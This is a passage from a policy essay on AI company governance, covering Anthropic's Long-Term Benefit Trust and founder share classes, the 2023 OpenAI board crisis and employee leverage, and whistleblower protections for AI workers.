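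The Danish evidence is less informative about private capture. Founders often hand over businesses that are already successful, which may explain some of the good results. Danish foundations also commonly have the company's survival as one of their purposes. OpenAI's mission could require the opposite, because OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. To keep this promise, the Foundation might have to sacrifice the growth and profits that the Danish studies use to measure success.

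## Control by a trust at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps the people who protect its mission more separate from its business than OpenAI does. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses four of the company's seven directors, but no trustee sits on the board, and the trustees are not supposed to gain when the share price rises. Since the stock-market listing in November 2026, the trust has shared control with Anthropic's seven founders, who cast 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Together, the trust and the founders leave outside investors with almost no say, but it is much less clear how well the trust could resist the founders.

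### The trustees

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

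None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may not weaken it as a safeguard against private capture, since a former central banker knows a lot about keeping an institution independent. But trustees who can't judge a model's dangers have to rely on people who can, many of whom work for Anthropic.

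The trustees, who choose most of the board, have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company can pay them for their time, as long as the amount doesn't depend on its success. The directors they choose can have a financial interest. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and one of the trust's choices, has stock units covering 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. Financial Express reports that a donor-advised fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing, although any gain on those would go to charity.

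A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting their duty, so its founding document has to give that right to someone else. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, quotes Anthropic's outside lawyers, who say that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of Anthropic for long enough. The lawyers do not list members of the public, for whose benefit the trust exists.

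### How the trust has used its power

The trust can elect and remove its share of the directors, and it can give advice. Under the prospectus, it has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). It therefore cannot halt the release of a model, a power that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would have to persuade the four directors they had chosen, who could outvote the other three. They could replace any of the four who refused and try again.

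The trust acquired this power gradually. At first it could choose one of five directors, and the number was due to rise to three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about documents its author obtained from the State of Delaware, dates the final step to November 2024. The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

The trustees were slow to use their right to choose a majority of the board, and for most of the period in which they held it, the trust didn't have a majority. Their fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026, about 17 months after they could first have chosen a majority. On 22 May the software executive Jay Kreps, whom the trust had also chosen, stepped down. That left a board of six, of whom the trust had apparently chosen three. The trustees may have been choosing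 carefully, and good candidates for such a board are scarce.

These appointments are the clearest recorded example of the trustees' influence. They affect safety decisions indirectly, because Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The trustees may also have advised on particular models, such as Mythos, which Anthropic released only to a limited group. But such advice is hard to trace from outside, and the executives are free to reject it. The limited release of Mythos shows that Anthropic was willing to hold back a model, but not that the trust made it do so.

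### The five share classes

Until 2026 the founders had no extra votes. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts of the prospectus, reports that the first confidential draft left control with the trust alone and that a later draft added a special share for the founders. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) had reported in August that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

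The listed company has five classes of stock. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

| Anthropic share class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Public investors, founders and others |
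| Class N | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the company's own Public Benefit Fund |
| Class F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders |
| Class T (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | The LTBT |
| Class E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the founders |

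The number of votes carried by the Class F share adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1% of the total. It would cast 1,004 votes if there were 1,000 Class A shares, and 2,008 if there were 2,000. Selling more stock to the public therefore never dilutes the founders' control. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through Class A shares, according to Financial Express, so if all seven agree, they control roughly 61%.

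Inside the LLC each founder has one vote, and a majority normally decides how to cast the share's votes. Any four founders can therefore direct them, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need two more founders to join them. If there is no majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of the Class A votes support it, the share's votes split 70 to 30 in favour. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders.

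Founder control is common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. At Anthropic, the founders' votes are almost independent of how much they own, which is much less common.

### Electing a director

The trust alone chooses four of the seven directors. The founders can't vote on these directors or remove them. The LLC's 50.1% is enough to elect anyone the founders choose for the other three seats, even if every other shareholder votes against. Public investors can elect a director only if the founders fail to agree among themselves.

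The founders also have a formal role in proposing candidates. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, on its nominating and governance committee. The trustees can elect their directors without that committee's permission, but a trust that wanted to show its independence from the founders might have preferred another arrangement.

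### Accepting a takeover

A merger normally needs approval from the board and then from shareholders with more than half of the votes. At Anthropic, the four directors chosen by the trust can block a merger at the board, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote.

Suppose a technology company offers $200 a share when the market price is $120. If the founders all vote against the offer, it fails by about 61% to 39%, even if every other shareholder votes for it. The buyer could bypass the board and offer to buy shares directly, but even if it bought every Class A share that the founders don't own, it couldn't elect a single director. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure may hinder unwanted mergers and offers of this kind, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

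This arrangement strongly protects against any hostile buyer, whether a competitor, an investment fund or a company acting for a government. It doesn't protect the public from a sale that the founders and the trust's directors both support. Other shareholders couldn't vote that sale down, however bad they thought it was for Anthropic's mission.

### Abolishing the trust's powers

The trust's original rules allowed it to be changed in three ways. Anthropic's outside lawyers described these in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where they called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders. They could also agree one with the directors, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees'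 agreement. The lawyers described this last route as a failsafe for investors, and said the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

Delaware's copy of the charter called the required vote the "Transfer Approval Threshold" and set one test for the period up to November 2025 and another for afterwards. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* counted it slightly in Anthropic's favour that the charter contained nothing worse, but said that all its concerns about the trust remained in some form.

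Accounts differ on the rule since the listing. Press reports mention a threshold of 85% of the voting power, while Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Both could be right if the charter again offers more than one route. The employees would presumably act through their Class E shares, which, according to Popular AI, carry votes on specified protections.

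The two versions would have very different effects. If changing the trust takes 85% of the general vote, outside investors can't do it alone, because the founders' share gives the LLC a veto. The founders can't do it alone either, because they have only 61% of the vote. They would need another 24 percentage points, or about three-fifths of the votes other shareholders have. If the threshold counts all shares and only 80% of those other shares take part, the founders would need more than three-quarters of the other votes cast. The proportion they need rises as they give away stock. Once they have given away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they would need almost 70% of everyone else's votes.

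Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic's founders and employees could together end the trust. If he is right, no outsider would have to agree, and the trust would last only as long as the employees were willing to refuse the founders, who are also their employers.

Another obstacle is that in Delaware the board must normally propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. Four directors chosen by the trust might well decline to propose abolishing the trust. A charter can avoid this problem by making a special share lapse automatically once a specified group votes for it, without the directors' approval. Who can call the vote therefore matters as much as the size of the vote required.

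While their special share exists, the founders would probably benefit most from abolishing the trust's powers, no matter who did it. If the trust's four seats became ordinary ones, the LLC's 50.1% would be enough to fill all seven. The founders also have the most votes on the trust's future.

### When the founders leave

The founders' share has no expiry date, but it depends on enough of them staying in the LLC. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further period of 450 days begins, according to Libnanews. When that period ends, at least 540 days after the number fell below three, Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The share can also end earlier, for example if the founders dissolve the LLC. With seven members and a minimum of three, the share could easily last for decades.

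Once it has gone, the trust still chooses four directors, and Class A shareholders elect the other three and decide the general votes. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will then run the company. This is broadly right about appointments, but the trustees still couldn't give the directors orders.

Staggered board elections would slow investors' efforts to gain influence at Anthropic. KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms ending in different years. A new owner might win the open seats at one annual meeting, but would then have to wait a year for the next election. Companies have long used this arrangement to deter takeovers, though most large American companies have abandoned it this century. It would matter most at Anthropic if the trust had lost its powers, because investors could then seek a majority of the board but would need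 at least two annual elections to win one.

The trust itself would be more exposed. Under an 85% rule, the founders would lose their veto and Class A shareholders would make the decision. A holder with more than 15% of the Class A votes could still block a change. The founders own about 22% of the class now, so together they could do this without the LLC, but not after giving away most of their shares. Sales by business partners could also alter the balance, because their Class N shares have no general votes but generally convert to Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer.

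Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone who does not care about the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But the new holder would choose most of the directors who decide what those provisions require, which weakens the safeguard.

### The case for insulation

Anthropic argues that its mission may require decisions that shareholders would reject. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure could lead to choices "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". There it also describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The seven founders have worked together since they left OpenAI in 2020. Anthropic's plan spreads control among them, whereas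 SpaceX's listing concentrated it in Elon Musk.

There is good reason to give the board some insulation from shareholders. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on computing will have shareholders who want a return, and delaying a model can be very expensive. Without special shares, investors who disliked a delay could replace the board at the next annual meeting. Anthropic's investors can't replace the directors, though they can sell their shares.

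Investors seem to have accepted the trust's control. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. Nobody knows what investors would have paid for a company with ordinary votes, but the sale shows that a public market can finance a developer on these terms.

Anthropic's insulation from investors is incomplete because some of them also supply it with equipment or financing. Zinner reports that Broadcom provides computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of stock at the listing. Google can still provide up to $10 billion of financing under a conditional agreement. Without votes, these companies can't choose directors, but they can still ask for favourable terms the next time Anthropic needs chips or money, and a board will usually listen to a supplier it can't easily replace.

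Freedom from investors also does not oblige a company to use that freedom well. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. Shareholders are also sometimes the ones raising safety concerns. Meta resisted shareholders who raised policy questions about children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, The Straits Times reports. Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes protected the company against pressure from those shareholders.

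### Whether the trust can resist the founders

The older criticism of the trust was that investors could overrule or abolish it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued in 2024 that a supermajority of shareholders could do this, and that Anthropic had not published enough for anyone to know how likely it was. Trustees who expected investors to remove them for blocking something profitable might never block anything.

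Two Harvard scholars, Fried and Reiter, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about the same feature, the power of a supermajority of Anthropic's investors to terminate the trust. In a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, they prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, and this power is the key difference between the two. It gives investors a sensible way out if a few unelected trustees start to destroy the company, but for the public it means that the people who profit from Anthropic can dismiss the people who are supposed to restrain it. Fried and Reiter wrote before the public knew about the founders' share, and that share has changed who would hold the power.

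If the 85% figure is right, the founders' share is large enough that investors can no longer abolish the trust against the founders' wishes, which largely resolves the criticism of 2024. But the trust now depends on the founders' support, which they could withdraw. It is safer than it was as long as the founders and trustees agree, but may be weaker if they seriously disagree.

If the founders wanted to give one government exclusive use of Anthropic's strongest model, and the trustees thought this would betray the mission, the trustees could ask the four directors they chose to forbid it. Those four can outvote the founders' three. This is a real check, and Meta's public shareholders have nothing like it. But to use it, the trustees would first have to learn of the plan, probably from people who work for the founders. They would then need all four of their directors to vote together, since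 a single defection or untimely resignation would cost them their majority. Finally, they would have to withstand any attempt by the founders to win over the staff. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it took him back within days.

The trust is better placed for this than OpenAI's nonprofit in one respect. Trustees who want to remove a director do not have to vote against themselves or a fellow board member, and they lose no money if the share price falls. If Hansmann and Thomsen's findings on Danish foundations apply here, the trustees' distance from the company may even help the business.

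Some of the remaining weaknesses would be easy to fix. Anthropic could give the trust its own staff whom the company could not dismiss, and a right to see safety information without going through executives. It could also prevent founders and employees from changing the trust without the consent of the trustees or of Class A shareholders other than the founders. This last change would take some power from the founders, who would have to agree to it.

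## What employees can prevent

A board that dismisses a chief executive still needs the staff to keep working. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive within five days of dismissing him, after most of the company's employees threatened to leave. Employees could use the same power against private capture, for example by refusing to train a model for one politician's private use. But in the clearest case so far, they used it to reverse the decision of a board whose job was to restrain the company.

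### Where the power comes from

Few people know how to train the most capable AI models, and those who do can quickly find another job. When Microsoft prepared to hire OpenAI's whole staff in 2023, it expected to spend about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million for each of the 770 employees, to match their pay and unvested shares, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire.

One person who resigns has little effect, because a colleague can take over the work. A threat to leave is powerful only when many people make it together, and each of them has to believe that the others mean it. A letter with a public count of signatures helps to convince them.

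Employees know what their company is building, often before its directors do. Two of OpenAI's directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on social media that the company had launched ChatGPT. An employee may also be the only person who sees a colleague misusing an unreleased model.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board's case against Altman came largely from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a report at the other directors' request. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Toner testified that there was no single cause and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026).

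On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They had told Mira Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, only the night before. Murati told Microsoft, the largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. He resigned that day, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

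By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that would employ Altman's team. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that he was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his staff.

The employees' letter circulated on Monday, and by that evening 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other counts differ slightly, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine. The employees wanted the remaining directors to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint new independent directors and resign. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes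 their warning that they otherwise "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary. Sutskever, who also signed, later testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

The employees also had money at stake. Jones (2023) reported in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft* that the crisis had put in doubt a deal that would let insiders sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

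On Tuesday Altman discussed possible new directors with Nadella and other Microsoft executives by text message. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Nadella rejected one candidate outright, and his chief technology officer answered another suggestion with "Strong strong no". That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

### Why the board gave way

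The directors had no duty to make a profit, so in principle they could have let the employees leave. The signatories claimed that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But given Microsoft's offer, the same people would probably have continued the work inside a company that no nonprofit controlled.

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She said it also made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and strengthened Altman's hand (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella said he wanted to keep the staff from scattering to competitors and to help the board regain control of its employees.

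Employees who wanted to prevent private capture might not find a backer like Microsoft, which stood to gain by keeping Altman's team together and selling the team's products. Microsoft would have had much less reason to spend $25 billion on researchers who were refusing to build something profitable. Such researchers could still start their own company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI in 2020, but OpenAI carried on without them.

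The board also made its own position worse. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the review found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. A board that explained itself and secured the support of senior researchers first might have kept more of the staff.

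WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Testimony in 2026 complicates this finding. In his report, Sutskever had also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Former directors said they had raised concerns about safety processes, according to Courthouse News. These accounts are compatible if the directors doubted that they could supervise Altman in general, rather than wanting to stop a particular product.

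The employees took away the board's ability to dismiss the chief executive, which was its strongest means of restraining him, but they did not force the release of a model that the board considered dangerous.

### Employees as shareholders

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) offers an explanation for the revolt. It builds on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" to mean companies gradually abandoning their social commitments under market pressure. In their account, the pressure comes from shareholders. Someone with a tiny stake in a public company may dislike pollution but still sell to a takeover bidder who will pollute more, because a single sale hardly affects the outcome. Directors who fear such a takeover then increase pollution themselves before it can happen.

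OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, but they also gave shares to people and companies they couldn't do without, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders". An ordinary investor can sell, sue or vote, whereas researchers can stop the work and a cloud supplier can turn off the computers. In November 2023, OpenAI's researchers and its cloud supplier, Microsoft, were on the same side.

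Employees who own shares in their company have a conflict of interest over safety decisions. Suppose an engineer owns 0.001% of a company worth $500 billion, a stake of $5 million. If the board delays a model for safety reasons and the company loses 10% of its value, the engineer loses $500,000. A colleague paid only a salary loses nothing unless the company cuts jobs, and might prefer the delay because it makes their job more secure.

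OpenAI's employees had had few chances to sell their shares, and during the crisis some outside investors considered valuing theirs at zero. The share sale went ahead after Altman returned and closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's $29 billion.

This timing fits the chapter's argument but does not prove it, and the chapter's account of what happened is explicitly speculative. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision, or fear of being among the few who had not. Microsoft's plan to match their unearned shares would have protected many of them financially even if OpenAI had collapsed. The revolt would probably have been smaller without the shares, but nobody can say by how much.

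Some people worry more that AI companies will give up too much of their investors' profit. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic let self-appointed individuals decide how much to sacrifice. Employees who own shares are a useful counterweight for anyone with that concern, but they are an unreliable safeguard for the public against private capture, because they are among the people who would keep the gains.

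### Paying employees differently

One remedy in the chapter is to make the number of shares an employee receives depend on safety. Suppose a researcher is due 1,000 shares in three years, but only 600 if the company has a serious accident. At $100 a share, the accident would cost the researcher $40,000. But if the rushed work that caused the accident also doubled the share price, the 600 shares would be worth $120,000, more than the $100,000 the researcher would have earned by being careful. The penalty has to be steep to change employees' incentives.

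Someone also has to decide whether the company has met its safety goals. A board that is starting to prioritise profit could change how those goals are measured, so the chapter suggests leaving the decision to an outside body similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The timing of pay is harder to fix, because a three-year award does little to discourage work that causes harm ten years later, and few recruits would accept pay that arrives only after the danger has passed.

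Paying employees in cash would remove the conflict more directly, but young companies seldom have enough. The chapter describes two kinds of loan that might provide it. A "corporate social responsibility bond" requires no repayment if the company meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes everyone else's stake. Both would make it expensive for shareholders to put profit ahead of the mission, but few lenders would want them.

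Anthropic's stock-market listing makes lack of cash a weaker excuse for the company and gives employees a public market for their shares. Employees who sell have less to lose from a delay and can better afford to resign on principle, although new share awards would recreate the conflict of interest. Giving shares away also reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Employees in Anthropic's donation match, for example, may still want the share price to rise so that their charities receive more.

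Shares can also keep employees quiet, as OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements showed.

### Collective action in 2026

Employees of competing companies have begun to act together. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI, after Anthropic refused an arrangement with the US Department of War. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. This tactic would work, they wrote, only if "none of us know where the others stand". Because they sought limits on military use rather than a ban, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon does not by itself show that they failed.

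A larger letter, Pacing the Frontier, appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it. The signatories work at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

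The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They were not asking for an immediate slowdown. The tools for this might include ways for one country to check that another had paused a large training run.

| | OpenAI employees' letter, November 2023 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
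|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 747 of 770 employees at one company | 1,324 people across several companies |
| Demand | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Develop tools for slowing AI |
| Who had to act | OpenAI's directors | The US government, with other countries |
| Threat | Mass resignation | None |

The signatories included employers as well as employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman in 2023 and was now OpenAI's chief scientist. Their names gave the request weight in Washington, but their involvement also shows that this was not mainly a revolt against management. Some signatories held very valuable shares, which counts against the idea that owning shares always makes people oppose restraint. But they gave up little by signing, because the letter committed nobody to slow down.

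Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that the world might at some point need to pace AI, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is that every company might prefer a general slowdown, but any company that slowed alone would fall behind.

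There is no good evidence that the letter caused OpenAI's pauses in training later that year. The letter did not address who should own AI companies or share in their profits. Slowing development could give the public more time to settle those questions, but it could also protect the companies already ahead.

### Seats on the board

Employees could also have a formal vote on how the company is run. In Germany, workers at larger companies elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. They elect a third of the board in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in bigger ones, though shareholders keep the deciding vote in a tie.

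In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) used a change in German law to study the effects of giving workers board seats. Previously, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform removed this requirement for corporations formed after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones, so two otherwise similar companies founded a few months apart could have different boards for decades. The researchers compared companies founded shortly before and after the cutoff. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

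The workers' board seats had no detectable effect on wages. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that the data rule out an increase of more than about 4%. Workers' share of revenue did not change either. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital per worker, although critics had predicted that they would invest less because workers would use their votes to claim the returns. An earlier summary of the study reported a much larger difference of 40–50% in long-term capital.

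Results elsewhere are similar. When Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 in companies with at least 150 employees, wages rose slightly and productivity rose more. A study of large French companies found similar effects, although French labour relations are more hostile. Jäger and Schoefer suggest that the effects are small partly because worker directors are almost always a minority, and partly because many European workers already have an informal say. They warn that the results may not carry over to the United States.

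This evidence suggests that an AI developer could give employees board seats without harming the business, but that doing so would not spread the gains much. The researchers did not measure whether board seats give employees control over how a company uses its technology. Unlike a typical German worker director, an employee with a large stake in an AI company could make millions from a higher share price, and so might vote much as an investor would.

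A few seats could still be decisive on a divided board. Anthropic's trust chooses four directors, and its founders can elect the other three. If employees elected two more, the trust would lose its majority, and the employees' directors would decide any dispute in which the other two groups each voted as a bloc. The effect on private capture would depend on whether the employees sided with the trust or with the founders, their employers. Sutskever's reversal at OpenAI shows how difficult that choice can be. He sat on the board as an employee and voted to dismiss Altman, then three days later joined his colleagues in demanding Altman's return.

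### Whether automation removes the check

If AI systems can do AI research, a company may no longer need the employees who could refuse to cooperate. In November 2023, only 23 people at OpenAI had not signed the letter threatening to leave, and they could not have kept the company running. If those 23 could have directed AI agents to do the work of the other 747, the board could have ignored the threat. With the same agents, a founder who wanted to misuse the technology could ignore such a threat too. With fewer employees, fewer people would also know what the company was doing.

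Employees' leverage need not weaken in step with automation. If AI did 90% of the research but ten people still made decisions that no system could make reliably, those ten could stop everything by leaving together, and ten people can organise more easily than 700. However, the company could choose them for their loyalty and pay each of them a fortune. Control would then rest with a very small group well before the company could do without people. The percentage of research tasks AI performs is therefore a poor measure of employees' leverage. The number of people the company cannot yet replace, and how soon it could replace them, matter more.

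Staff numbers are not yet evidence that developers can manage with few people. OpenAI has grown from 770 employees in 2023 to about 4,500 in 2026. But a growing business also hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff, so the total could keep rising even as the company came to depend less on its researchers. A drop in what companies will pay to recruit whole research teams would be a clearer warning. Microsoft's $25 billion plan shows how much it valued such a team in 2023, before automated research was a serious alternative.

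Employees who expect to become replaceable have a reason to bargain now for rights that would remain after they lose their leverage. They could ask for a seat on the board, or for a contract that lets an outside body inspect how the company uses its models. Anthropic's employees already have a limited vote through their own share class, but if automation shrinks the workforce, fewer people will hold it.

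## Whistleblowers

A whistleblower is someone who reports danger or wrongdoing inside an organisation to a person or body that can act on it. Whistleblowing takes only one person, unlike a mass resignation, so it could still expose private capture at a developer that has automated most of its research.

An employee who speaks up can lose their career and still achieve nothing. Laws reduce that risk only for reports on particular subjects, so the employee has to know something the law treats as reportable. They need to report it to someone with the power to investigate, since a journalist can publish a story but can't order a company to hand over its records. They also need protection from dismissal and from quieter reprisals, such as demotion or blacklisting. Finally, they must be free of secrecy contracts, unlike OpenAI's departing employees.

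### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI's equity did not trade on any exchange, so employees could normally sell it only when the company organised a sale, and OpenAI could exclude people from those sales.

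*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week the company was telling former employees that it would not do so and releasing them from the promise. But a company can silence people with a clause it never enforces, because those who sign and keep quiet never find out whether the company would have enforced it.

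In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked developers to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to create an anonymous route for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They listed deeper inequality among the risks, along with loss of control over AI. They did not think special corporate structures would be enough to make developers accept oversight.

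A month later, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. They alleged that the contracts made staff give up federal whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting possible violations of securities law to the agency, and it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC rarely comments on a complaint unless it brings a case, so outsiders seldom learn the outcome.

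### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models signed in September 2025, adds to the protection that a general state law gives employees who report illegal conduct. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill in the US Congress.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
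|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general whistleblower law | All employees for breaches of law; only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents for catastrophic risks | Breaches of law, including SB 53; catastrophic risks, even if no law is broken | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act; other government agencies for breaches of law | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees; a fine of up to $10,000 |
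| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public as a last resort | Varies by country; the employer must prove that it did not retaliate |
| US securities law | Employees of listed companies and their contractors; anyone who reports to the SEC | Securities fraud, fraud on shareholders, breaches of SEC rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress; the SEC for the strongest remedies | Reinstatement and back pay, doubled for those who went to the SEC; possibly a reward |
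| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Someone inside the company with power to act, a federal regulator, the attorney general or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

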